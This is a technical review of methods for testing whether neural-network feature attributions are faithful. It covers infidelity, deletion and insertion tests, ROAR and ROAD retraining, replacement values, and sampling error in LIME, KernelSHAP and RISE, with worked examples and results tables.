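The result lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better. It is undefined for the max function because removing either feature alone causes the same fall of 0, which leaves no variation to correlate, and there is only one subset of size two. If the test mixed subsets of both sizes, any two equal positive scores would get a 1, including $(50, 50)$, whose infidelity is over 4,900 when the three removals are equally likely. Correlation is better suited to methods whose scores are not in the units of the output, but it doesn't change when an attribution exaggerates every effect a hundredfold.

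### Three attributions, three winners

Shanklin and colleagues describe all such measures by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight published measures in this form. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use different altered inputs. Infidelity counts an accurate prediction as success, where comprehensiveness counts a large fall. Faithfulness correlation combines its comparisons with a correlation, while most of the other measures take an average. (Tests that retrain the network don't fit this scheme.)

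Their proof that the measures can reverse each other's rankings uses a model with four on-off features. The score is 20 when all four are on, and switching off one feature at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions, taking the top two features of each as its selection:

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
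|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(12, 3, 2, 1)$ | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| $(2, 4, 3, 1)$ | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| $(2, 1, 4, 3)$ | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution does better on one test. The infidelity test here removes one feature at a time, so the attribution that lists the four resulting drops in score has no error. But when only its top two features, 1 and 2, are on, the score is just 1. Feature 1 matters a great deal when the others are present but hardly at all without them. The model is fairly ordinary, since switching on a feature never lowers its score.

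Shanklin and colleagues conclude that such disagreements are not measurement errors. Each formula correctly computes a different quantity, so averaging the measures wouldn't reveal a true value behind them.

A proof that measures can disagree doesn't show how often they do. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 explanation methods and 17 measures to four document-reading models, using eight datasets. Several faithfulness measures agreed moderately to strongly about which methods were better. Infidelity and monotonicity didn't agree with the others, and the team judged both unreliable. Their version of infidelity replaces the whole input with a noisy reference. Yeh and colleagues' result implies that such a test mostly checks whether the scores add up to the right total, which may explain the disagreement.

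*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) uses a less common measure. It builds a simple predictor from an explanation method's scores and tests how well that predictor matches the network on new data. When methods were compared on the same dataset, model and split, their rankings by this measure had a correlation of 0.452 with their rankings by faithfulness correlation. The two measures therefore partly agree, but a developer could easily choose a different method depending on which measure they used.

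Agreement between measures can also mislead, because two measures that both black out the top-ranked features will tend to agree even if blacking out is a poor way of removing them. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter et al., 2026) treats deletion and insertion scores as complementary evidence because the results depend on the replacement values, the regions and the order of removal.

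### Choosing a measure for a purpose

If no measure is correct in general, the choice should depend on what the explanation is for, Shanklin and colleagues think. They work through the case of refused loans. Under the official interpretation of the American disclosure rule, the reasons a lender gives must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with Shapley values. Their method compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in predicted risk among the factors, and names the factors with the largest shares.

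Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score (the log-odds of default), but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries 2.5. The Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, so a notice that gives two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But if the credit-use figure were a clerical error, correcting it alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor, and the applicant would have no reason from the notice to check it.

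Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also disagree in this case. Resetting the two factors in the notice, late payments and inquiries, to their reference values lowers the score by 5.5. Resetting late payments and credit use lowers it by 7, so that pair is more comprehensive. But if only two factors keep the applicant's values, late payments and inquiries account for 5.5 of the added risk, while late payments and credit use account for only 3. The original notice is therefore better by sufficiency.

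Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of a notice settles some of this. A notice explains why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, and it should show applicants where they fell short. Both are reasons to use a reference profile close to the approval threshold, whereas the Wells Fargo illustration used a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor. The purpose doesn't settle how to treat factors that act together. Helping people find errors is a reason to measure the effect of changing one factor, as occlusion does. But when two factors are each enough to trigger a penalty, as in the max function, changing only one leaves the penalty in place, so occlusion identifies neither.

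The view seems right, but the loan case shows its limit, because even a detailed legal setting leaves an important choice open. The view also gives a lender some room to pick whichever measure makes its explanations look best, so the justification is much more convincing if the lender gives it before seeing the results.

### Searching for the best score

If a measure captured the quality of an explanation, researchers could simply search for the explanation with the best score and would have little reason to invent methods and then test them. Zhou and Shah ran such a search for a sentiment classifier, using sentences with an average of 19 words. Their search builds a ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. It reached an average comprehensiveness of 0.740 and sufficiency of 0.020. LIME, the best existing method, got 0.682 and 0.033, and a random ranking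 got 0.218 and 0.212.

A measure of faithfulness may become less reliable once people optimise for it. Zhou and Shah looked for signs of this and found few. The explanations optimised for one measure also did well on average on several others, and were competitive in tests where the researchers knew which words mattered. But most of those other measures also work by deleting words, so they are not very independent of the first.

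In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) optimise the insertion and deletion areas for images. They train a second network to rank the pixels, because a photograph has too many for a search like Zhou and Shah's. At each training step they choose a random number $k$, keep the $k$ top-ranked pixels, and replace the rest with zeros, noise or blur. They then adjust the second network to keep the classifier's probability for its original answer high.

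On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Møller and colleagues' method had an average insertion area minus deletion area of 0.494 over four classifiers, compared with 0.422 for RISE, and ran roughly 3,000 times faster. It came first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.395 against 0.532 for RISE, even though it was trained for this score and RISE wasn't. Møller and colleagues suggest that this is because their network predicts a ranking for each new photograph without testing any changes to it, and sometimes focuses on the wrong area.

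A single ranking of features also cannot always be best for every subset size. Suppose one feature alone gives an output of 0.5, while two others give 0.9 together and nothing separately. The best single feature is then not part of the best pair, so no ranking is best at both sizes. Møller and colleagues acknowledge that their method is guaranteed to find the best subset of every size only if each of these subsets contains the smaller ones, which is unrealistic for many models. The method still works when this condition fails, but its ranking is then a compromise between sizes.

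In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) aim for one explanation that is optimal on ten measures at once. They prove that an attribution achieves this if its scores, summed over the removed features, correlate as well as possible with the change in output for every collection of removals. The proof assumes that such an attribution exists, and often none does. Shanklin and colleagues' four-feature model has none. Removing feature 1 lowers the output more than removing feature 3, and removing feature 2 lowers it more than removing feature 4, so the attribution must have $a_1 > a_3$ and $a_2 > a_4$. But removing features 3 and 4 together lowers the output by 19, and removing 1 and 2 together lowers it by only 14, which requires $a_3 + a_4 > a_1 + a_2$ and contradicts the first two inequalities. Guo and colleagues also replace the squared error in infidelity with a correlation, which removes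 one of the main differences between the measures before they are unified.

In practice, the method trains a network first to imitate explanations from existing methods, keeping only those that score reasonably well on all ten measures, and then to increase the correlation directly. It had the best average rank, or tied for it, on all 12 combinations of model and dataset. That is a good result for a compromise, but the method isn't optimal on every measure. For one classifier of retina scans, it came first on only one of the ten, and KernelSHAP beat it on six. KernelSHAP and LIME were also limited to ten perturbed samples per explanation, far too few for a fair comparison on images. The detailed results give identical scores, to the last digit, for two classifiers on two different datasets, so at least one set must be wrong.

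### When perturbation grades perturbation

Saifullah and colleagues found occlusion to be the most faithful method overall, but many of the tests it passed work much like occlusion itself. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) argues more generally that some measures resemble the explanation method so closely that they mainly measure the resemblance.

Some measures favor a particular method by construction. Zhou and Shah prove that no method can beat occlusion on two measures: whether removing the top-scoring word changes the decision, and how well the scores correlate in rank with the effects of removing each word alone. Those effects are occlusion's scores, so the second measure compares them with themselves. Sarpong and Commey note that a method designed so that its scores add up to the change in output will trivially pass a test of whether they do. Zhou and Shah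 also point out that one can build a winning measure for any method by scoring explanations on how close they are to that method's output.

Still, it is sometimes reasonable to use the same kind of perturbation to produce an explanation and to test it. If an applicant wants to know whether correcting one figure would change a lender's decision, the direct way to find out is to change that figure and run the model again. Occlusion has an advantage in that test because it measures what the applicant asked about.

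It is also fair to test an attribution on perturbations that weren't used to make it, just as models are tested on held-out data. This shows how well the attribution predicts the effects of new perturbations. LIME's predictions for new masks, for instance, can be badly wrong, either because it had too few samples or because the network is far from linear. In the max example, the minimum infidelity of 1/9 is due to nonlinearity.

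Such a result does not justify ranking methods in general. Occlusion's zero infidelity under single removals follows from algebra, whatever the network does, so it is no evidence that occlusion describes networks better than Shapley values do. Testing each method on perturbations that suit competing methods is more informative, as with KernelSHAP's loss on random squares.

Held-out masks can't reveal an error that the explanation and the test share. If a network responds to a grey patch as if it were road, covering part of a photograph with grey will change the output even if the covered part was irrelevant. Occlusion will give that part a high score, and a deletion test with grey patches will confirm it. Detecting the error requires evidence from outside the procedure, such as a different replacement value or a case where the correct explanation is already known.

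Researchers can also use known cases to grade the measures themselves. Chan and colleagues proposed *diagnosticity* in 2022, defined as how often a measure gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends the idea to explanations written in ordinary language, and uses edited models to obtain pairs in which one explanation is known to be more faithful.

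Yeh and colleagues ran a small test of this sort with people. They made images with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one network to rely on the picture and another to rely on the caption. Sixteen people saw explanations and had to say which half the network used. They were right 88% of the time with the attribution that minimised infidelity when either half was removed, and 47% to 53% of the time with gradients, smoothed gradients and integrated gradients, about the same as guessing. The first attribution had the lowest infidelity by construction, but that didn't guarantee that people would find the right half. It helped that the perturbations removed the same two halves that the participants had to choose between.

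## Do perturbed inputs give a fair test of the model?

When a deletion test greys out part of a photograph and the score for "bamboo forest" falls, the grey may have hidden evidence the network was using. The network may also have reacted to the grey itself, because its training photographs had no such grey patches. An input unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution, and training does little to control how a network responds to one. Sarpong and Commey call that response extrapolation. In an example from *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022), a classifier tends to label any image with many random black pixels "dog", which can distort the Shapley values for a photograph of a dog.

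### How much of the fall is lost evidence?

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, separated the two causes by training new networks. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, with the average colour. A standard network, ResNet-50, classified 76.68% of the clean photographs correctly, but only 0.5% of the altered ones. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way classified 63.53% correctly.

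The remaining 10% of pixels held enough evidence for 63.53% accuracy. Lost evidence therefore explains at most 13 points of the 76-point fall in the original network's accuracy. The rest of the fall occurred because the network could not handle images with 90% of their pixels removed.

The pattern of the removed pixels also matters. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, ran a deletion test on ImageNet and found that removing random pixels at first lowered the score faster than removing the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. Taken at face value, this result would make a random map the better explanation. They noticed that the best-scoring methods, such as the plain gradient, select isolated pixels, as random removal does, while Grad-CAM selects solid regions.

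To separate the effect of which pixels are removed from the effect of scattering the holes, the researchers took the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, between 15,000 and 30,000 of the roughly 50,000 in each image, and removed a random part of that set. This lowered the score faster than removing pixels in Grad-CAM's order or at random from the whole image. The advantage was largest when about half of the set was gone, and it disappeared as further removal merged the holes. Grad-CAM had therefore found pixels that mattered, but scattering the holes did extra damage unrelated to the pixels' importance.

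An extreme replacement value can completely hide the differences between explanation methods. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* used a transformer, a network that divides each image into patches and weighs them using attention. When the test replaced patches with a black far outside the normal intensity range, a random ranking had a deletion area of 0.355, and six explanation methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358. The random ranking scored 0.512 and the methods between 0.336 and 0.417 when the test instead blocked the network's attention to the removed patches. A developer who used only the black patches would have concluded that none of the methods was much better than guessing.

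The top of the ranking also changed, though the gaps were well within the margins of error. A method called Gradient Attention Rollout scored higher than Grad-CAM with black patches, Grad-CAM scored higher when patches were set to the scan's minimum intensity, and the two tied with attention blocking. The loss of contrast under black patches is the stronger finding, but it comes from a single network that classified only 57% of the test scans correctly.

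### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues turned their experiment into a test of attributions called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network and compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training set.
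4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test set. The lower it is, the better the attribution.

Because the new networks were trained on images with such holes, the holes themselves should no longer cause errors, and a fall in accuracy should reflect missing evidence. Hooker and colleagues argue that the colour used to fill the holes is uninformative only if the network has learned to treat it that way.

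The study compared each method with a random ranking and with one from a Sobel filter, which marks edges in the picture. Neither ranking depends on the network. The images came from ImageNet, Food 101 (food photographs) and Birdsnap (bird photographs). The study used 540 altered datasets, including some for a reverse test that keeps the top-ranked pixels, and trained five networks on each to average out chance differences.

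They first checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{b}\,\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } z > 0$$

Here $z$ determines the label, $\eta$ is noise shared by all features, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is separate noise for each feature. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are non-zero, so only four features carry information about the label. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed features in the correct order, in a random order, and in reverse order, the worst possible ranking.

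Under the worst ranking, the 12 uninformative features are removed first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as it would under a good ranking, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 were gone. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining gives a good score to a completely wrong ranking.

The fitted model probably does use the 12 features, so that conclusion is too quick. They carry the shared noise, and a linear model can use them to subtract it. In a two-feature version, one feature is $z/10 + \eta$ and the other is $\eta$. The model recovers $z$ by taking the difference and multiplying by ten. If the test sets the second feature to zero, the output becomes $z + 10\eta$, which is mostly noise. The model therefore depends heavily on the second feature, even though that feature alone carries no information about the label. In the 16-feature data, a retrained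 model can cancel the noise using only the four informative features. The test without retraining correctly showed that the original model relied on the other 12, and the test with retraining correctly showed that a new model could do without them.

### What the retraining test found

The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy, in per cent, after the top 90% of pixels were removed. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that blocks negative values as they pass back through the network. SmoothGrad averages the maps for several noisy copies of the image, its squared form averages the squares of those maps, and VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues applied each of these three to all three basic methods, and the table shows the lowest accuracy among the three versions.

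| Ranking of pixels | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad (best version) | 64.93 | 69.19 | 47.71 |
| Squared SmoothGrad (best version) | 11.09 | 8.34 | 5.21 |
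| VarGrad (best version) | 10.41 | 15.69 | 5.20 |

The three basic methods did worse than random here and in almost every other case. The exception was guided backpropagation, which did slightly better than random on all three datasets when only 10% of the pixels were removed. Without retraining, all three methods had appeared to work.

SmoothGrad made the gradient and integrated gradients worse. On Food 101, for example, accuracy after removal rose from 78.36% to 83.14% for the gradient, almost the accuracy on intact photographs. SmoothGrad improved guided backpropagation, but not enough to beat random removal at the 90% level. The squared and variance forms of SmoothGrad were far better than everything else. They worked best with the gradient on ImageNet and Food 101, and with guided backpropagation on Birdsnap.

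The basic methods did poorly partly because the test ranked pixels by signed score. This put pixels with large negative gradients at the bottom of the list, although changing them would strongly affect the output. Squaring each score before ranking, which gives the same order as taking its absolute value, made all three methods slightly better than random. The saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues already use absolute values, so the worse-than-random result doesn't apply to them directly. But squaring alone explains little of squared SmoothGrad's success.

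Hooker and colleagues also tried the reverse test, keeping the top-ranked pixels and replacing the rest, so that higher accuracy is better. They considered it less useful because the methods scored closer together. On Birdsnap, though, its results conflicted with those of the main test. SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients had been among the worst methods at choosing pixels to remove, but it scored highest when only the top 10% of pixels were kept. Its accuracy was 65.36%, compared with 55.89% for the best squared or variance form and 37.24% for random pixels.

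### A different network

ROAR evaluates an explanation of one network by removing the pixels it highlights and training new networks on the altered images. Suppose the original network diagnoses X-rays by reading a hospital tag in the corner. A faithful map highlights the tag, so ROAR removes it from every image. The new networks then learn to use the lungs instead, so accuracy stays high and the faithful map gets a bad score.

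Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't use the original network and that redundant evidence can hide a feature's importance. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If accuracy doesn't fall, they suggest removing progressively more pixels and looking for a sudden drop, which would mean that the last copy of some evidence had been removed. Such a drop can show that redundancy exists, but not which copy the original network was using.

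They exclude models that ignore some of their inputs, such as very small decision trees. If such a model uses only one of two redundant features, a random ranking of the features can score higher than the best possible ranking, unless the tester recomputes the attribution after every round of retraining.

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, construct a case where even a fall in accuracy is misleading. Each input is two independent coin flips, and the label is the first flip, but a badly trained model relies on the second. A faithful attribution highlights the second flip. Removing that flip leaves the label perfectly predictable, so the attribution gets the worst possible score. An attribution that always highlights the first flip, whatever the model does, gets a perfect score because a retrained model can only guess once that flip is removed. Attributions therefore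 score well by finding the evidence for the label in the data, which makes them faithful only if the model uses that evidence.

Retraining also scores a method over a whole dataset, so it can't assess the explanation of a single prediction, as Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. For example, a doctor can't use it to check the heat map for one scan.

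### Evidence in the shape of the mask

Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution marks the object, and the test paints over it, but a retrained network can still learn the answer from the position of the paint. This example comes from Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. To measure how much information masks reveal in practice, they trained a network on masks alone, with no pixel values, for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. It reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks from one method, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

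They describe the leak with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For the class $C$, the mask $M$ and the altered image $\tilde{x}$,

$$I(C;\tilde{x}) = \underbrace{I(C;\tilde{x} \mid M)}_{\text{from the pixel values}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{from the mask's shape}} - \underbrace{I(C;M \mid \tilde{x})}_{\text{shape information not visible in } \tilde{x}}$$

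The test is supposed to measure only the contribution of the pixel values, but a retrained network's accuracy can also depend on what the mask's shape reveals about the class. If the removed pixels all have one recognisable colour, the network can recover the mask from the image and use all the class information in its shape. Rong and colleagues trained a small network to spot the replaced pixels, and it made almost no errors.

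Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the removed pixels harder to spot. It sets each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting the four direct neighbours by 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones by 1/12 each. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, this gives a system of linear equations that a computer can solve quickly. ROAD then adds a little random noise to keep the network from detecting the averages.

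Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, first by removing the most important pixels first and then by removing the least important first. A sound test should give similar rankings both ways. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 when they used the average colour and retraining, and 0.61 with the new replacement. The new replacement also made retraining nearly unnecessary. Rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 for the average colour. Skipping retraining cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

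Changing how removed pixels were replaced also changed SmoothGrad's ranking. With a flat colour, SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients was the worst of four related methods at choosing pixels to remove first, which matches Hooker and colleagues' result. With ROAD's replacement, it was the best of the four in both removal orders. The claim that SmoothGrad doesn't help therefore depends on replacing pixels with a flat colour.

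*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses ROAD on ImageNet as a check against this kind of leak and reports that its own method ranks first.

### Why blurry maps do well

Song and colleagues found a weakness that ROAD doesn't remove. They took attribution maps and blurred them slightly, or replaced each value with the largest value among its neighbours. Neither operation looks at the network or the photograph, so neither can add information about the network. Yet both usually improved the score. They made 81 comparisons for each operation and each test, across three datasets:

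| Test | Blurring improved the score | Taking the local maximum improved the score |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

Song and colleagues compared two kinds of random removal on bird photographs, neither of which uses any information about the network. With 50% of each image removed, retrained networks reached 71.0% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered and 28.2% when they formed a single rectangle. With 90% removed, the figures were 62.0% and 5.3%. The likely reason is that a network can learn to fill in scattered holes from the surrounding pixels, but not a large solid one.

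Across the unprocessed maps, a measure of roughness explained 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, was the main exception to the effect of blurring.

These findings weaken Hooker and colleagues' positive results. Hooker's team noticed that squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread across the picture. Some of the large advantage in the table may therefore come from the shape of the removed regions. Scattered random pixels are also a poor control for a method that removes solid regions; a random rectangle of the same area would be fairer.

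Song and colleagues' argument is also limited, because blurring can make existing information easier to use even though it can't add any, just as reducing the hiss on a recording makes it easier to understand. If a gradient map is noisy, a blurred copy might rank the pixels better. Their result therefore shows that a better score doesn't prove a map contains more information about the network, but it doesn't prove that blurred maps are less faithful. They recommend reporting the roughness of the maps alongside the score.

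Deletion and ROAR are also biased in opposite directions. Wang and Wang found that scattered holes do the most damage to a network that hasn't trained on holes, as in deletion. Once the network has trained on them, as in ROAR, solid holes do the most damage. Switching from deletion to ROAR can therefore change which method scores best even if every attribution stays the same.

### Changing the replacement value

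The replacement value can change which feature ranks first, even when nothing is out-of-distribution. Let $f(x) = x_1 + 3x_2$, with the input $(6, 1)$, so the output is 9. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 6, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 3, so $x_1$ should rank first. If the test instead lowers each feature by the same small amount $\delta$, the output falls by $\delta$ for $x_1$ and $3\delta$ for $x_2$, so $x_2$ should rank first.

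| Perturbation | Output when $x_1$ goes first | Output when $x_2$ goes first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 9, 3, 0 | 9, 6, 0 | $x_1$ first |
| Lower by 1 | 9, 8, 5 | 9, 6, 5 | $x_2$ first |

Occlusion with zeros and integrated gradients from a zero reference both give the scores $(6, 3)$, which do better on the test with zeros. The plain gradient gives $(1, 3)$, which does better on the other test. The two sets of scores order the features differently even though the model is fully known and has no interactions between features, and neither order is a mistake. Wang and Wang make the same comparison and conclude that the two attributions have different goals, one to divide up the output and the other to measure sensitivity, so a single test shouldn't rank them.

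Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a general version of this result for linear models when the test replaces features with zeros. They also claim that the gradient scores best when the test adds random noise between 0 and 1. But adding this noise to features with positive weights raises the output on average, so the order that gives the lowest deletion area is the reverse of the one they state. If the test subtracts the noise instead, as in the example, their conclusion that the best method depends on the replacement holds.

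They then tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The replacement values included noise, single colours, local averages, shuffled pixels and images with some frequencies removed. Rankings by deletion changed greatly depending on the replacement values, while rankings by insertion looked much more stable.

The stability was a bad sign. To measure how far an image was from the training data, Picard and colleagues compared the network's activations on it with those on the most similar training image. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, and on average 80% of its score accrued while the image was still out-of-distribution. It therefore mostly rewards whichever method makes the image resemble the training data fastest. Deletion starts from the real photograph, and most of its score comes from images that are still fairly normal.

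Rankings by insertion area minus deletion area also varied with the replacement. On a vision transformer, deletion was just as unstable, and insertion was slightly unstable too.

Picard and colleagues want a replacement to remove information, which they measure by how far the network's class scores shrink, while keeping the image familiar to the network. None of the existing replacements they tested did both. The ones that removed the most information also produced the strangest images. The network often confidently assigned a class to a plain grey or black image, which a person may see as empty. They also reject replacements generated to match the rest of the photograph, because these can put back the evidence the test is meant to remove.

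Their own replacement is an image made for the particular network. It uses the fact that any image is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position, or phase. They fix the strengths $r$ at their average over the dataset, so that the result has some of the statistics of a photograph, and search for the phases $\varphi$ that bring the activations just before the final layer as close to zero as possible:

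$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \left\| f_\ell\bigl(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\bigr) \right\|_2^2$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds up the waves to form an image, and $f_\ell$ is the network up to that layer. When the activations are zero, the class scores depend only on the final layer's constants, so the image provides no evidence for any class. The test then copies pixels from this image into the holes.

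This replacement balanced removing information and staying familiar better than the fixed ones did. The resulting images look very different from one network to another, which supports the idea that no single colour or texture is neutral for all networks. But the two measures of this balance are indirect, so the result doesn't establish that rankings made with this replacement are right. Also, even if an image is neutral as a whole, a piece of it can stop being neutral when pasted into a photograph.

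### Is an odd response still a fact about the model?

Hase and colleagues point out that if a trained network's score falls after some features are replaced, the replacement undoubtedly caused the fall. A network trained on images with features replaced might have responded differently, but it would be a different network. This weakens much of the case for retraining. On this view, the 0.5% accuracy on randomly greyed images correctly describes the original ResNet-50, while the 63.53% accuracy after retraining describes other networks.

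For some purposes, it is enough to know how the network responds to perturbed inputs. For example, if a camera's lens may get dirty, its owner will want to know how the network responds to dark patches, even if they were rare in the training data.

Usually, though, people read a heat map as a claim about evidence in the photograph, for example, that the network answered "bamboo forest" because of the stalks on the left. If the network's score for that answer falls when the stalks are greyed out, the fall supports the claim only if the grey itself had little effect. The replacement both removes the stalks and adds grey, and either change could have caused the fall.

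A network can't have learned how to treat a kind of input that its training data didn't contain, so its response may depend on accidents such as its random starting weights. Hase and colleagues object to such inputs for this reason. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) considers a model that gives the correct output for every realistic input but behaves differently elsewhere. The model's Shapley values can be far from those of the true function. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) calls this a "garbage-in-garbage-out problem" and treats it as the clearest reason to avoid unrealistic inputs.

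The reply also doesn't help anyone choose a replacement value. Tests with black patches, minimum-intensity patches and blocked attention each accurately showed how the MRI network responds, but they led to different conclusions about how much better than chance its heat maps were. A radiologist would still have to know which kind of removal corresponds to a scan without the lesion.

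## Does drawing more samples, or choosing them better, help?

LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE estimate their scores from a random sample of the possible masks. A small or unrepresentative sample can add error to any caused by the replacement value. Drawing more masks reduces this sampling error, but it doesn't fix scores that would be misleading even if every mask were used.

### Noise and bias

The max example shows both errors. KernelSHAP's scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ must add up to 1. Suppose the software draws $n$ other masks at random, each keeping one feature, and $n_1$ of them keep $x_1$. The regression then minimises

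$$n_1(1 - a_1)^2 + (n - n_1)(1 - a_2)^2 \quad \text{with } a_1 + a_2 = 1,$$

which gives $a_1 = n_1/n$. If seven out of ten masks happen to keep $x_1$, the scores are 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.5 and 0.5. The standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it converges on, is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. That is 0.16 for 10 masks, 0.05 for 100 and 0.005 for 10,000, so each extra decimal place takes a hundred times as many masks.

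Choosing better masks can help more than adding more masks. If the software pairs each mask with an opposite mask that keeps exactly the features the first one removes, half of the masks keep $x_1$ and the estimate is exact after one pair.

Drawing more samples or choosing them better doesn't correct a poor replacement value. In this example, if the replacement value is 1, every sample gives the scores $(0, 0)$. The standard error is then zero, but the scores are useless to someone who wants to know what happens when the features drop to 0.

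More generally, suppose single samples vary with standard deviation $s$, and the estimate converges on a value that is off by $b$ from the one the user wants. Then

$$\text{expected squared error} = \frac{s^2}{n} + b^2.$$

With $s = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$, the typical error falls from 0.19 with 10 samples to 0.11 with 100, but no number of samples brings it below 0.10.

### How much do explanations vary between runs?

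Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, explained the same predictions repeatedly and compared the five highest-scoring features from each run. They divided the number of features two runs had in common by the number that appeared in either run, so two lists that share four of their five features score 4/6, or 0.67. Limited to 500 perturbations per explanation, LIME averaged between 0.65 and 0.77 on six datasets, which included criminal records, credit applications and ImageNet photographs. This means that about one of the top five features typically changed from run to run.

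LIME's neighbourhood width affects both the noise in the scores and the value they converge on. Suppose a photograph has 50 super-pixels, each kept or removed at random with equal probability, and each removal halves a mask's weight $\pi$. Most masks then remove about 25 super-pixels and have almost no influence on the fit. A standard estimate of the effective number of masks is $(\sum \pi)^2 / \sum \pi^2$, which here is about 0.5% of the number drawn, so a thousand masks provide roughly as much information as five equally weighted ones. A wider neighbourhood lets more masks influence the fit, but it also changes the value the scores converge on, as in the max example. Widening it until the results are repeatable can therefore produce stable scores that no longer answer the original question.

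A variant called GLIME draws masks near the original more often, instead of giving distant ones less weight, so it avoids wasting masks. In this example, it would keep each super-pixel with probability 2/3 and count every mask equally. In the comparison by Chugh and colleagues, GLIME's overlap between runs on ImageNet was 0.92 and LIME's was 0.70, but GLIME's was lower than LIME's on the other five datasets.

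RISE sometimes produces much the same map whatever the photograph shows, so its explanations can be stable without being faithful. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) found that about 7% of RISE's maps closely resembled the average of the random masks. This happens when hiding any part of the picture barely changes the output, for instance because the object fills the picture. RISE then adds up the masks with nearly equal weights, so the map shows which pixels the masks happened to keep most often. Dividing each pixel's total by the number of masks that kept it, as RISE's definition as an average requires, would give a nearly flat map instead.

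### Attaching an interval to each score

BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which Slack, Hilgard, Singh and Lakkaraju introduced in 2021, give each score a credible interval. This is a range that contains the score with a stated probability, provided the method's assumptions hold. Chugh and colleagues set out the calculation for the LIME version. It assumes that the network's output for a mask $z$ is

$$v(z) = z^{\top} a + \text{error}, \qquad \text{error} \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(0, \sigma^2/\pi(z)\bigr).$$

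Masks far from the original have a low weight $\pi(z)$, so the method expects larger errors for them. Before seeing any outputs, it assumes that the scores $a$ are probably near zero. Let $Z$ hold the masks as rows, $W$ their weights and $y$ the network's outputs. The estimated scores are then

$$\hat a = V Z^{\top} W y, \qquad V = (Z^{\top} W Z + \mathrm{I})^{-1}.$$

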